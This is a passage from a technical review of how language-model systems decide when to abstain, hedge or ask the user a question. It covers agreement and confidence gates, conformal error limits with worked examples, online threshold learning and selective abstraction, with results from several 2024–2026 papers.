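Without supplied text, C is 0 and the condition becomes A + P ≥ 1.35. Three different answers cannot pass, because A is then 1/3 and P cannot exceed 1. If two of the three agree, P must be at least 0.68, and if all three agree, P must be at least 0.35. If the model repeats a falsehood word for word, A and P are both 1 and the deficit is 0.33, well under the cut-off, so the system releases the falsehood.

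An answer can also pass with almost no agreement if its words come from the supplied text. When every content word of an answer appears in that text, C is 1 and A + P needs to reach only 0.35. Three contradictory answers already contribute 0.33.

Hintsanen wrote 50 test items by hand, ten of each of five kinds. In one kind, the supplied text contained the answer. In the other four, the text was empty or irrelevant, two sources contradicted each other, the text was on topic but lacked the answer, or the prompt demanded a confident answer to an unanswerable question. The right response to these 40 items was to abstain. The experiment compared the plain model, an instruction to abstain when the evidence is insufficient, the gate alone, and the instruction and gate together. The table converts the published percentages into items out of 50.

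| Condition | GPT-3.5-turbo: wrong answers / needless abstentions | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 25 / 0 | 19 / 0 | 15 / 0 |
| Instruction only | 3 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Gate only | 12 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 9 / 0 |
| Instruction and gate | 2 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Always abstain | 0 / 10 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 10 |

The gate removed between 6 and 13 wrong answers per model without removing any right ones. It did worst on contradictory sources, where it let GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o answer 7 of the 10 items. The models picked one source and repeated its claim, which kept A and P high, and C rose because the claim's words were in the text.

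The instruction did far better than the gate on every model. Adding the gate to the instruction removed one more wrong answer from GPT-3.5-turbo and changed nothing for the other two models. Hintsanen counts 22 model calls per question for the full system, so the extra calls helped very little on these items. The headline accuracy of 96–98% should be compared with the 80% that a system would score by refusing all 50 items, since correct abstentions count as successes. The gate alone scored 76%, 80% and 82% on the three models.

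The gate did better in a second test, in which Hintsanen used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and supplied no text. The instruction made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstain on all 100 questions, but GPT-3.5-turbo on only 62. The gate blocked 98 to 100 answers from each model. Hintsanen concludes that the gate provides a minimum level of abstention however well the model follows instructions.

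But the test counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one, so refusing everything would again have earned a perfect score. The test therefore cannot show whether the gate separates true answers from false ones. With C fixed at 0, the gate probably blocked many answers because their wording varied. P measures shared words, and two correct sentences may share few of them.

Hintsanen gives no derivation of the 0.55 cut-off and reports no other value. The TruthfulQA questions tested the same cut-off on new data, but the system should not have answered any of them, so they could not show whether the cut-off was too strict. Only ten of the 50 original items were questions the system should have answered, which is too few to estimate how often the gate would refuse needlessly.

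### Scoring the facts behind an answer

Chain-of-Self-Questioning does not sample repeated answers. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, built it on verbal confidence in the separate facts that an answer needs. The basic version, called Grounded, works as follows:

1. The model lists the pieces of information it would need to answer the question.
2. For each one, it states the claim it would rely on and a confidence from 0 to 100.
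3. The program averages the confidences and abstains if the average is below the cut-off.
4. Otherwise, the model answers using the accepted claims.

The confidence prompt runs separately for each piece of information, so a question with five pieces takes seven model calls. Averaging can also hide a doubtful claim. Four claims at 100 and one at 50 average 90, which passes even the strictest cut-off Şenol tried, although the answer may depend entirely on the claim at 50. A version called Critical averages only the claims the model labels essential. Another, Adaptive, also requires the essential claims to average at least 0.65 with none below 0.40, and then checks the answer for contradictions.

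Şenol tested eleven models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. When the models answered directly, with no option to abstain, they gave 87.2 right and 12.8 wrong answers per 100 questions on average. They did slightly worse when prompted to think first, with 86.9 right and 13.1 wrong. The table gives the right and wrong answers per 100 questions at each cut-off.

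| Cut-off | Grounded: right / wrong | Critical: right / wrong | Adaptive: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 83.6 / 10.9 | 83.8 / 10.7 | 80.6 / 10.5 |
| 0.60 | 83.6 / 10.8 | 83.8 / 10.6 | 80.6 / 10.5 |
| 0.70 | 83.5 / 10.8 | 83.7 / 10.6 | 80.6 / 10.5 |
| 0.80 | 83.2 / 10.5 | 83.3 / 10.3 | 80.6 / 10.3 |
| 0.90 | 78.7 / 8.9 | 79.4 / 9.2 | 77.6 / 8.9 |

Moving the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.80 hardly matters. Şenol explains that the models' stated confidences cluster together, so few questions have averages in that range. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports extreme clustering in small models, which gave the top confidence rating in 87–97% of trials.

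At a cut-off of 0.90, the Grounded version gives 3.9 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than direct prompting and 8.5 fewer right ones. Withholding the same number of answers at random would leave 11.2 wrong answers per 100 questions, so the selection helps, but only by 2.3. Şenol also found that, on average, 69% of the abstentions fell on questions that the same model had answered correctly after thinking first, compared with 87% if the abstentions had been random.

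Under the cost rule from the first section, the best option in the sweep depends on the ratio of the penalty for a mistake to the reward for a right answer. Direct prompting scores best when the ratio is below about 1.7. The best Grounded setting is 0.80 for ratios between 1.7 and 2.8, and 0.90 for ratios between 2.8 and 8.8. Above 8.8, the system should never answer.

Some of the abstentions may be unrelated to the cut-off. In the multiple-choice test, the final prompt lets the model reply "ABSTAIN" even after its claims have passed, while both baselines had to pick an option. Şenol did not test a baseline that was allowed to abstain. This is a serious omission because a plain instruction accounted for most of the effect in Hintsanen's experiment.

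The error rates are also strangely uniform. Eight of the eleven models scored between 89.0% and 89.2% with direct prompting, including Mistral 7B and GPT-5.5, which have very different abilities. Mistakes in the answer key could produce such a ceiling, and a gate would then look better or worse than it is because of errors the models did not make.

The paper is inconsistent about when Şenol chose 0.90. It calls the value prespecified, but its methods section says Şenol chose it after evaluating all five cut-offs. Choosing it afterwards would not overturn the main finding, because every version at every cut-off gave fewer wrong answers than the think-first baseline for all eleven models. But it could make the gain at 0.90 look somewhat larger than it would be on new questions.

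Şenol kept the 0.90 cut-off for a second dataset, 300 short-answer questions from Natural Questions, and tested five of the models on it. Direct prompting gave 59.7 right and 40.3 wrong answers per 100 questions. The Grounded version gave 55.6 right and 27.4 wrong, while withholding the same share of answers at random would have given 49.6 right and 33.4 wrong. The Grounded version filtered better here than on TruthfulQA, since it removed about three wrong answers for each right one it lost.

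At a cut-off of 0.90, 10% of the released answers were wrong on TruthfulQA, but 33% were wrong on Natural Questions. Suppose a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses three, and an abstention scores zero. This cut-off then scores about 52 points per 100 questions on TruthfulQA, the best of the five settings. On Natural Questions it loses about 27 points, which is worse than never answering.

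### Moving a cut-off to another model or dataset

Agreement scores have the same weakness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when one leading model had an agreement score of at least 0.8 on questions from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, 48% of its answers were wrong. A designer might well choose 0.8 as a cautious threshold. The figure of 48% is rough. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, identifies the model as GPT-4.1 and notes that the data came from runs by students on a graduate course, who did not record the exact model versions.

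Changing a model's settings can alter what a score means, even when its weights stay the same. Althoubi compared two sizes of the model Qwen3 with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, the models made fewer errors, but their errors were more alike. For the larger model on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 30% to 49%. It rose in all ten combinations of model size and dataset. An agreement cut-off chosen with reasoning off would therefore probably catch a smaller share of the errors with reasoning on. Gates based on token probabilities can fail more severely. In the smaller model, a high answer probability predicted a right answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on, so a gate built for one mode would tend to accept wrong answers and reject right ones in the other.

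A fixed cut-off sometimes keeps its error rate steady but loses coverage. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested the verbal confidence of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 questions about short videos. With up to 18 frames from each video, one cut-off gave 9.4% wrong answers at 63.7% coverage. With only six frames, the error rate stayed at about 9% but coverage fell to 53.7%. Ortiz counts this as a failure because the model's median confidence stayed at 0.9 even though it had a third of the evidence. The failure is fairly harmless for someone who cares mainly about avoiding wrong answers.

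A stricter test is to fix a threshold and apply it elsewhere without looking at the new answers. *SIEVES* (2026) did this with a small model that scores the visual evidence behind an answer. The researchers chose the threshold on 3,695 held-out examples from one model and applied it unchanged to five datasets answered by another, OpenAI's o3. The scores remained useful in many settings, but the researchers concluded that the test does not show that the method controls the error rate on unfamiliar data.

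## Conformal abstention: setting the cut-off to meet an error limit

A designer can decide what error rate users will tolerate and use questions with known answers to find the cut-off that achieves it, instead of picking a cut-off by hand. The limit also has to hold on new questions, which nobody has graded. Conformal methods add a correction for this, which works as long as the new questions resemble the graded ones.

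### Tuning on held-out questions

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, used the plain approach, which has no correction. On held-out questions, they chose the loosest threshold that kept the error rate among released answers within a target. They then used that threshold on test questions.

This can fail by chance when the sample is small. If 5 of 50 released answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 22%. Searching for the loosest threshold that passes makes the problem worse, because a threshold is more likely to pass if its error rate on the held-out questions happens to be lower than its true rate.

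The score itself can also make an error limit impossible to meet. Phillips and colleagues tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia, biomedical and medical questions. On TriviaQA, Qwen3 4B gave many answers with a semantic entropy of zero, some right and some wrong. No entropy cut-off can separate these answers, so no cut-off can reliably bring the error rate below the rate among them. With Ministral 8B on the biomedical questions, no entropy score got the error rate down to 15% without rejecting nearly every answer.

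At strict targets, Phillips and colleagues recorded error rates for these scores that were well above the target. This may be partly because, when a tuned system answered nothing, they recorded the model's error rate without abstention, even though no wrong answer would have reached a user.

They also trained a simple classifier, called a correctness probe, to predict from the model's internal state whether its answer would be right. The AUROC on TriviaQA shows that neither signal is always better:

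| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Combining the probe with an entropy score usually brought the error rate closer to the target, since the probe can give different scores to answers that all have zero entropy. The main exception was semantic entropy on the medical questions, the hardest set, where adding the probe did not reliably help. The probe needs labelled training examples in addition to those used to set the threshold.

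### A conformal rule for the threshold

Conformal prediction methods use labelled cases to give a statistical guarantee about the next case, without assuming any particular distribution of the data. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) applied one of these methods, conformal risk control, to a language model. They used Gemini Pro both to answer questions and to judge whether its answers matched.

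For each question, the model gives a greedy answer, which the user may see, and ten more answers at temperature 0.9. The researchers tried two scores for how well the ten support the greedy answer:

- For the match count, the model rates the similarity of the greedy answer to each of the ten on a scale from 0 to 10, with the question in view. The score is the number of ratings above a cut-off.
- For the expected match count, a single prompt lists all ten answers and asks how many mean the same as the greedy one. The score is the average of the possible replies, weighted by the probability the model gives each.

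The expected match count takes one call instead of ten and can be a fraction, which allows finer thresholds, but it needs access to token probabilities.

The researchers also needed an automatic way to grade thousands of answers against reference answers. On TriviaQA, they accepted an answer if it contained at least half the words of the reference. This rule made no mistakes on 100 pairs they checked by hand. It made 13 mistakes on 100 pairs from Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place, where answers are often long. For this dataset, they had Gemini rate how similar each answer was to the reference, and used the hand-checked pairs to choose the pass mark. They chose 7, the lowest mark that gave only four errors.

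To choose the abstention threshold, let W(λ) be the number of wrong answers that the system would release on n calibration questions if it required a score of at least λ. For an error limit α, the rule picks the lowest λ for which

(W(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Suppose there are 50 calibration questions, the model answers 35 correctly, and the limit is 10%:

| Match count required | Answers released | Wrong answers | (W + 1)/51 | Wrong share of released answers |
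|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 15 | 0.314 | 30% |
| 4 | 39 | 8 | 0.176 | 21% |
| 6 | 32 | 5 | 0.118 | 16% |
| 7 | 27 | 4 | 0.098 | 15% |
| 9 | 18 | 2 | 0.059 | 11% |
| 10 | 13 | 1 | 0.039 | 8% |

The rule sets the threshold at 7. Without the added 1s, it would accept a threshold of 6, because 5 wrong answers out of 50 is exactly 10%. At 7, the system withholds 11 wrong answers and 12 right ones.

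The guarantee is

P(the system answers the next question and the answer is wrong) ≤ α.

Conformal abstention assumes that the calibration questions and the next question are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Questions drawn independently from one fixed pool satisfy this.

The added ones stand for the next question. If that question were pooled with the 50 others, we could find the loosest threshold that releases at most 5 wrong answers among the 51. Under exchangeability, any of the 51 questions is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that the new one is among those errors is at most 5/51, or 9.8%. In practice, the correctness of the new answer is still unknown, so the rule counts it as wrong. The resulting threshold is at least as strict as the pooled one, so it releases no additional wrong answers and the 9.8% bound still holds.

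The same formula gives a limit on the grader's error rate. With four errors in 100 pairs, the limit is (4 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 5%, so the error rates measured on Temporal Sequences may be as much as 5 percentage points too low on average. A 5% limit on the measured error rate could therefore mean a true rate of 10%.

The guarantee averages over possible calibration sets as well as new questions, so a developer's one set may give a true error rate above α. The guarantee alone allows up to half of all calibration sets to give a true rate of 2α or more. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tested rules whose guarantee holds with 95% probability over the choice of calibration set. These need a larger safety margin, but with enough calibration data the better ones gave nearly the same results.

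### Results on two datasets

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used up to 3,200 calibration questions from Temporal Sequences and 800 from TriviaQA. The table shows their results for the largest calibration sets, converted to right and wrong answers per 100 questions. The last column uses the log-probability of the greedy answer as the score.

| Dataset and limit | Match count: right / wrong | Expected match count: right / wrong | Log-probability: right / wrong |
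|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | 82.3 / 6.5 | 80.1 / 8.2 | 69.7 / 8.4 |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | 58.0 / 1.5 | 63.4 / 3.5 | 34.8 / 3.8 |
| TriviaQA, 20% | 72.6 / 13.4 | 74.3 / 14.2 | 48.6 / 14.3 |
| TriviaQA, 10% | 0 / 0 | 27.6 / 7.1 | 39.4 / 6.2 |

Every entry is within its limit. The match scores worked very well on Temporal Sequences, where about 12% of answers were wrong when the system answered nearly everything. At the 5% limit, using the match count to decide which answers to withhold left 1.5 wrong answers per 100 questions, while withholding the same number at random would have left about 7.

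On TriviaQA at the 10% limit, a system using the match count refused every question, so even requiring all ten samples to match was not strict enough. On more than about a tenth of the calibration questions, then, the greedy answer must have been wrong even though all ten samples appeared to support it. About 20% of answers were wrong when the system never abstained, so in roughly half of the errors the samples agreed with the wrong answer, or a lenient judge counted them as agreeing.

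The expected match count did answer about 70 of the 200 test questions at this limit, but about 20% of those answers were wrong, the same as with no gate. The error rate is a rough estimate because it comes from so few answers, but the example shows that a system can meet the guarantee while choosing which questions to answer no better than chance.

The correction matters most when calibration data are scarce. With 60 calibration questions from Temporal Sequences and a 5% limit, the uncorrected rule let through 5.9 wrong answers per 100 questions on average, and the conformal rule let through 3.4. The conformal rule also abstained more often, on 36% of questions compared with 25%. With 3,200 calibration questions, the two rules were almost identical. A 5% limit needs at least 19 calibration questions, because with fewer, 1/(n + 1) alone exceeds 5%. With 10 or 15, the conformal rule always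 abstained.

### Errors per question and errors per answer

The guarantee limits the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, so a system that always abstains meets any such limit. Users see only the answers, so selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong, matters to them. On TriviaQA with the expected match count, the system answered 34.7% of all questions and got 7.1% of all questions wrong. Its selective risk was therefore about 20%, even though the guaranteed limit was 10%.

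The per-question limit can still work well as a gate if the score is good. *Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) sampled 16 chains of reasoning per problem and applied the conformal rule to the agreement score, using 200 problems for calibration. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, Qwen3-8B's majority answer was right 53.6% of the time. With a limit of 10%, the gate let through answers to half of the problems, and 84% of those answers were right. With a limit of 5%, it let through answers to 39% of the problems, and 90% were right.

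Gu and colleagues also prove that abstaining raises accuracy among the released answers exactly when right answers pass the threshold more often than wrong ones. When answers were scored by expected match count on TriviaQA, about 35% of both right and wrong answers passed. At the 10% error limit, weighting each chain of reasoning by a quality score from another model raised the share of hard MATH problems answered from 50% to 55%, with almost the same accuracy.

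It is harder to guarantee a limit on the share of given answers that are wrong. Tightening the threshold never adds a wrong answer, but it can raise this share if it removes a larger fraction of the right answers than of the wrong ones. The simple conformal rule requires an error measure that never rises as the threshold tightens, so it does not cover this case. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a high AUROC, which shows that errors are ranked well, does not certify the error rate of the selected answers.

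One solution is to require that an upper confidence bound on the error rate, rather than the observed rate, stay below the limit. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses this approach to limit errors among accepted answers with high probability, again under exchangeability. This approach needs much more data than using the observed rate. In the worked example, requiring a match count of 10 released 13 answers, one of which was wrong. The observed error rate is 8%, but the 95% upper bound is 32%. Even with no errors, certifying a rate below 10% takes 29 released answers, and more if the designer tries several thresholds and corrects for the multiple tries, as Learn-then-Test methods do.

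Some limits are out of reach without heavy abstention, however good the score. If a model's error rate is μ, a perfect score would withhold only wrong answers, and the system would still have to refuse at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of all questions to bring the wrong share down to α. For a model that is wrong 30% of the time and a limit of 10%, this is 22%. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested five models that were wrong on 80% of NQ-Open questions on average, which gives a minimum of 78%. Kotte tried to certify thresholds for 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit. The most successful method certified 80 of them, and all 80 stayed within their limits on test questions. At a limit of 10%, Kotte could certify almost nothing on question answering.

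### A bound based on the model's internal geometry

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that the chance that a given answer is right is more useful than the per-question limit, because anyone can see whether a system has answered. In their method, α is instead the share of questions to leave unanswered. The designer chooses α and sets the threshold so that a share 1 − α of the n calibration questions have uncertainty scores below it. The chance of answering the next question is then at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

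Bayes' rule then gives a lower bound on correctness. If c of the calibration answers are right, and a right answer passes the threshold with probability at least 1 − β,

P(right | answered) ≥ (1 − β)/(1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) · c/n.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 calibration answers are right, the system answers half of the questions, and 70% of right answers pass the cut-off. The bound is 0.70 × 0.60/0.501, or 84%.

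The formula treats c/n as the model's true accuracy, but c/n is only an estimate. With 60 right answers in 100, the true accuracy could be from about 50% to 70%. The bound is therefore less strict than the guarantee it resembles. The designer also fixes the coverage instead of the error rate, so they have to try different coverages to find one with an acceptable bound.

The method works with any uncertainty score. Xu and colleagues compute theirs from a single answer and the model's internal state, so it does not measure whether answers agree. In each layer of the network, the MLP block updates the vector (a list of numbers) that represents a token. Researchers think these blocks store much of a model's factual knowledge. The score reflects how much the update contributes, how far it changes the vector's direction, and whether the resulting direction is typical of right answers. A trained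 program uses these measurements to adjust the model's confidence in each token.

On Gemma 3 4B, the AUROC of this score ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 across six datasets, compared with 0.44 to 0.75 for semantic entropy. The new score had an advantage in this comparison because it used 80% of the labelled data for reference and training, while semantic entropy needs no training. The answers given were right 75% of the time on average.

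### When the questions change

All these guarantees depend on exchangeability, which fails if users start asking harder questions than those in the calibration set. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not directly extend to such a shift.

Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another in 16 runs, with a 10% limit on errors among the answers given. With a fixed threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in 14 runs. The models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new data, so even with a score that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, a system would have had to refuse 33% to 82% of the questions to meet the limit. Before recalibrating, a designer can check for this problem by grading the model's answers to a small sample of the new questions and calculating the minimum share the system must refuse.

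Kotte also tested a threshold that changes after each output, and it too exceeded the error limit in 14 runs. This result is hard to interpret because the update rule, as published, lowers the threshold after errors, which would make the system answer more often when it should answer less often.

### Adjusting the threshold from feedback

Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, designed a system that learns its threshold while in use, from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer. It has 1,000 candidate thresholds, each with a weight, and handles every question in four steps:

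1. It draws a threshold at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
2. It answers if the score, based on agreement among five sampled answers, is at least the threshold.
3. It assigns a loss to the outcome.
4. It reduces the weights of the thresholds that would have led to a loss.

For a run of 30,000 questions and an error limit of 10%, the loss is 0 for a right answer, 0.994 for a wrong answer and 0.105 for an abstention. Under the cost rule from the first section, answering is better when the chance of an error is below about 10.6%, because the loss for a wrong answer is about 9.5 times the loss for an abstention.

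The system learns quickly because one piece of feedback applies to many thresholds. If it gives an answer with a score of 0.8 and gets a thumbs-down, it would have given the same wrong answer at any threshold up to 0.8. If it abstains, it would also have abstained at any other threshold above that answer's score.

Lee and colleagues prove that, unless the system abstains nearly all the time, the share of its answers that are wrong can exceed the limit only by an amount that shrinks as the number of questions grows. This holds for any sequence of questions, even one chosen by an opponent who has seen the system's earlier decisions. The bound is loose, though, and for 30,000 questions, half of them answered, it allows an error rate about 14 percentage points above the limit at 95% confidence.

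Error rates in the experiments were much closer to the limit. In a simulated conversation of 15,000 questions with a 10% error limit, about 11% of GPT-5.4's answers were wrong by the end, compared with 19% without abstention. In longer runs of 60,000 questions, Lee and colleagues mixed TriviaQA with the harder Natural Questions. The error rate was 7.0% when 20% of the questions came from Natural Questions, and 13.8% when 80% did.

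A system that meets the limit overall can also exceed it for some users. Across these mixtures, 16–21% of the answers to Natural Questions were wrong, compared with 5–7% on TriviaQA. Someone who asked only the harder kind of question would see an error rate about twice the limit.

Lee and colleagues used language models to supply the feedback. In the tests on the two question sets, the grader saw the reference answer and agreed with human graders on about 92% of a sample. Real users, however, often do not know the answer and may give a thumbs-up to a plausible but false one. The system would then learn to release more false answers.

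Feedback on released answers also arrives too late to enforce a strict limit. Kotte proves that if the questions can change arbitrarily, a system that learns only from the answers it releases cannot guarantee that it will always stay within a limit unless it never answers. After a sudden change, its next answers may all be wrong before any feedback arrives. The proof by Lee and colleagues avoids this problem because it allows errors to exceed the limit temporarily. Kotte also tested a monitor that learned whether the withheld outputs were right, and it stayed within the limit in all 16 runs. When the limit was achievable, the monitor released 65–97% of outputs, but this method requires checking outputs that users never see.

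## Giving a vaguer claim or asking a question instead of refusing

The gates in the earlier sections either release an answer or withhold it. When an answer scores low, a system can also make the claim vaguer, add a hedge, or ask the user a question. These options can keep correct answers that a refusal would discard, but a hedge or a question only helps if it comes at the right moment and the user responds sensibly.

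### Replacing doubtful claims with vaguer ones

A biography may contain dozens of claims, and refusing to release any of it because a few are doubtful wastes the rest. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, propose selective abstraction, which replaces each doubtful claim with a less specific one:

1. The model writes an answer and splits it into single claims.
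2. It gives each claim a confidence from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim below the threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions. Each must be true if the one before it is true, and the last option is to say nothing.
4. The model scores these versions, and the program picks the most specific one above the threshold.
5. The model writes up the chosen claims as a new answer.

In one example, the open model gpt-oss-20b wrote a biography of the film director George Cukor and gave his birth date as 4 August 1899 instead of 7 July 1899. With the threshold at 75, the revised biography put his birth in the 1890s, which is true but vaguer than necessary, since the year 1899 was correct. The biography also gave a false birthplace, St. Paul, Minnesota, which remained at this threshold and was removed only at 98.

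The published error rates for this biography are consistent with 30 wrong claims out of 43 in the original and 13 out of 34 at a threshold of 75. By those counts, the number of correct claims rose from 13 to 21, which could not happen if the method only removed claims. At a threshold of 98, the error rate fell to 17%, but little was left to read, and the text described Cukor as "an older adult" at the end of his life.

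Risk here is the share of claims in the answer that Wikipedia does not support, according to an automated checker. Coverage needs a new meaning, because the system answers every question. Goren and colleagues define it as the share of the original information that the revised answer keeps. They measure the information in a claim c by how far it narrows down the possibilities:

I(c) = 1 − log(number of entities that fit the claim) / log(number of entities of that type)

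Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has an informativeness score of 0.39, and "born in England" has a score of 0.28. Replacing "born in London" with "born in England" keeps about 70% of the information that deleting the claim would lose.

Under these definitions, vague answers score slightly better than they should. If 4 of 10 claims are false and the system catches two of them, deleting those two leaves 2 false claims out of 8, or 25%. Replacing them with vague but true claims leaves 2 out of 10, or 20%, although the reader sees the same two false claims in both cases.

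Goren and colleagues tested six open models on 36 requests for biographies from the FactScore benchmark and 76 questions on other subjects from LongFact. The table gives the error rate in percent, averaged over all levels of coverage.

| Model | Biographies: removing / replacing claims | Other subjects: removing / replacing claims |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3 / 44.3 | 36.0 / 28.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.5 / 61.6 | 42.6 / 36.4 |
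| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 48.3 / 38.6 | 27.9 / 22.9 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 61.0 / 51.0 | 32.2 / 28.7 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 57.8 / 49.0 | 20.9 / 19.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.2 / 40.4 | 23.5 / 21.7 |
| Average | 57.5 / 47.5 | 30.5 / 26.3 |

Selective abstraction, which replaces claims with vaguer ones, beat removing claims in every case. It also beat simply telling the model either to match its level of detail to its uncertainty or to revise its own answer. At equal coverage, selective abstraction's error rate was 9 to 12 points lower on average.

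The error rates are still high, partly because the confidence scores are mediocre (their AUROC was 0.74 for gpt-oss-120b). These scores are the model's verbal confidence rather than a measure of agreement between samples. The claim-by-claim version of semantic entropy could replace them, but it needs 18 extra answers per claim, and the biographies here average 48 claims, so each biography would take over 860 answers. Sampling is more practical for short questions. Goren and colleagues describe earlier work by Yona and colleagues that merges several sampled answers into a more general one. For example, if the sampled answers are 1931, 1934 and 1938, the merged answer could be "the 1930s".

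A revised answer can also mislead even when each of its claims is defensible. Qwen3 30B Thinking wrote that the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity campaign, raised $115 million in eight weeks and a further $2.8 million during the 2010s. At a threshold of 90, the system dropped the first figure, which is correct, and kept the second. A reader would underestimate how much the campaign raised by a factor of about 40.

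Goren and colleagues choose the threshold by applying the conformal approach from the previous section to single claims. For each calibration claim, they find the lowest threshold at which the selected version is true, which is 0 if the original is true. For an error target α, they then use the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these n values. With 99 claims and a target of 10%, this is the 90th smallest. The rule in effect treats a deleted claim as correct, so it limits errors as a share of the original claims, and the share among the remaining claims can be higher.

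The guarantee assumes that claims are exchangeable, but a model that knows little about one person will get many claims about that person wrong together. Each calibration set for the biographies had about 500 claims from only about 11 biographies, which is much weaker evidence than 500 unrelated claims would be. Over 600 runs per benchmark, the average error rate was close to the target, though individual runs varied.

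### Asking the user

An agent that has to take a specific action, such as buying a shirt, cannot fall back on a vaguer claim, but it can ask the user a question. Asking helps when the user has left out a detail that only they can supply, such as colour or size. If the request is complete but many products look alike, the user has nothing to add, and the agent should look more closely or proceed with care. A single confidence score may be low in both cases, so it is not enough to decide whether to ask.

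*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the model report two numbers at every step. Before acting, the model rates its uncertainty about the request: 0 if the request has exactly one correct reading, 0.5 if it leaves open something the user probably cares about, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent must ask for clarification if the rating is 0.5 or higher. After choosing an action, the model also states its confidence in that action. Both numbers come from a single output, so the method needs no repeated sampling.

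Matsnev tested five models in two simulated environments, an online shop (WebShop) and a household (ALFWorld), with 100 tasks in each. Half the tasks had a detail removed, such as a product's colour or the object to move. If the agent asked a question about one of these tasks, it received the full request and carried on. The comparison agents could also ask questions, but they reported only one confidence score.

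The main measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the agent's questions that concerned vague tasks) and recall (the share of vague tasks on which it asked). Accuracy is the share of all tasks on which the agent correctly chose whether to ask. The table averages the results over the five models.

| Agent | WebShop: F1 / accuracy / tasks completed | ALFWorld: F1 / accuracy / tasks completed |
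|---|---|---|
| One score | 0.18 / 32% / 10% | 0.39 / 58% / 41% |
| One score, kept in the agent's history | 0.21 / 29% / 8% | 0.50 / 63% / 41% |
| Two scores | 0.46 / 49% / 10% | 0.68 / 68% / 37% |
| Always ask | 0.67 / 50% / – | 0.67 / 50% / – |

Using two scores worked better than using one. Matsnev does not report the last row, which follows from half the tasks being vague. On WebShop, an agent that asked every time would have had a higher F1 than the two-score agent, whose decisions were no more accurate than coin tosses. These results are averages across models that behaved very differently. The published rates imply that GLM-4.7 asked on 34 of 41 vague tasks and 15 of 38 clear ones, while gpt-oss-120b asked on 12 of 47 vague tasks and 37 of 44 clear ones.

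Better questions did not lead to more completed tasks. Matsnev suggests that the extra instructions use up reasoning that the model needs for the task itself. Across all the benchmarks, including three without missing details, the completion rate was 28.6% with one score and 27.0% with two, a difference that could be due to chance.

Matsnev also used the confidence scores to predict which tasks would fail, and found that the rule for combining the steps could matter more than the method that produced the scores. With GPT-5.1 on the ordinary ALFWorld tasks, the AUROC of one method was 0.65 when Matsnev averaged the steps and 0.91 when he multiplied them. With multiplication, all three methods were within 0.06 of each other. Random numbers in place of the confidences scored 0.92, because failed tasks ran longer and a product shrinks with every step. (The paper's formula is a geometric mean,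 which should largely correct for length, but the reported calibration errors fit a plain product.)

A request can also be ambiguous because of what the agent sees. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and a model picks it from 24. When the researchers made the descriptions vaguer, the model spread its stated probabilities over more pieces. When they added look-alike pieces instead, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the stated uncertainty hardly changed. The model often switched to a look-alike with almost as much confidence. A model that asks for clarification only when its stated uncertainty is high would miss many of these errors.

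### Whether hedges match the samples

A hedge such as "I think" or "probably" could tell the reader what repeated sampling would show, without the reader having to sample. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested this on 16 models and 10 datasets. A judge model rated how decisive each claim sounded, from 0 to 1, and checked how far 20 further answers agreed with it. For an answer with N claims, the score is

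F = 1 − (1/N) · Σ |decisiveness − agreement|

and the researchers average it so that every level of agreement counts equally.

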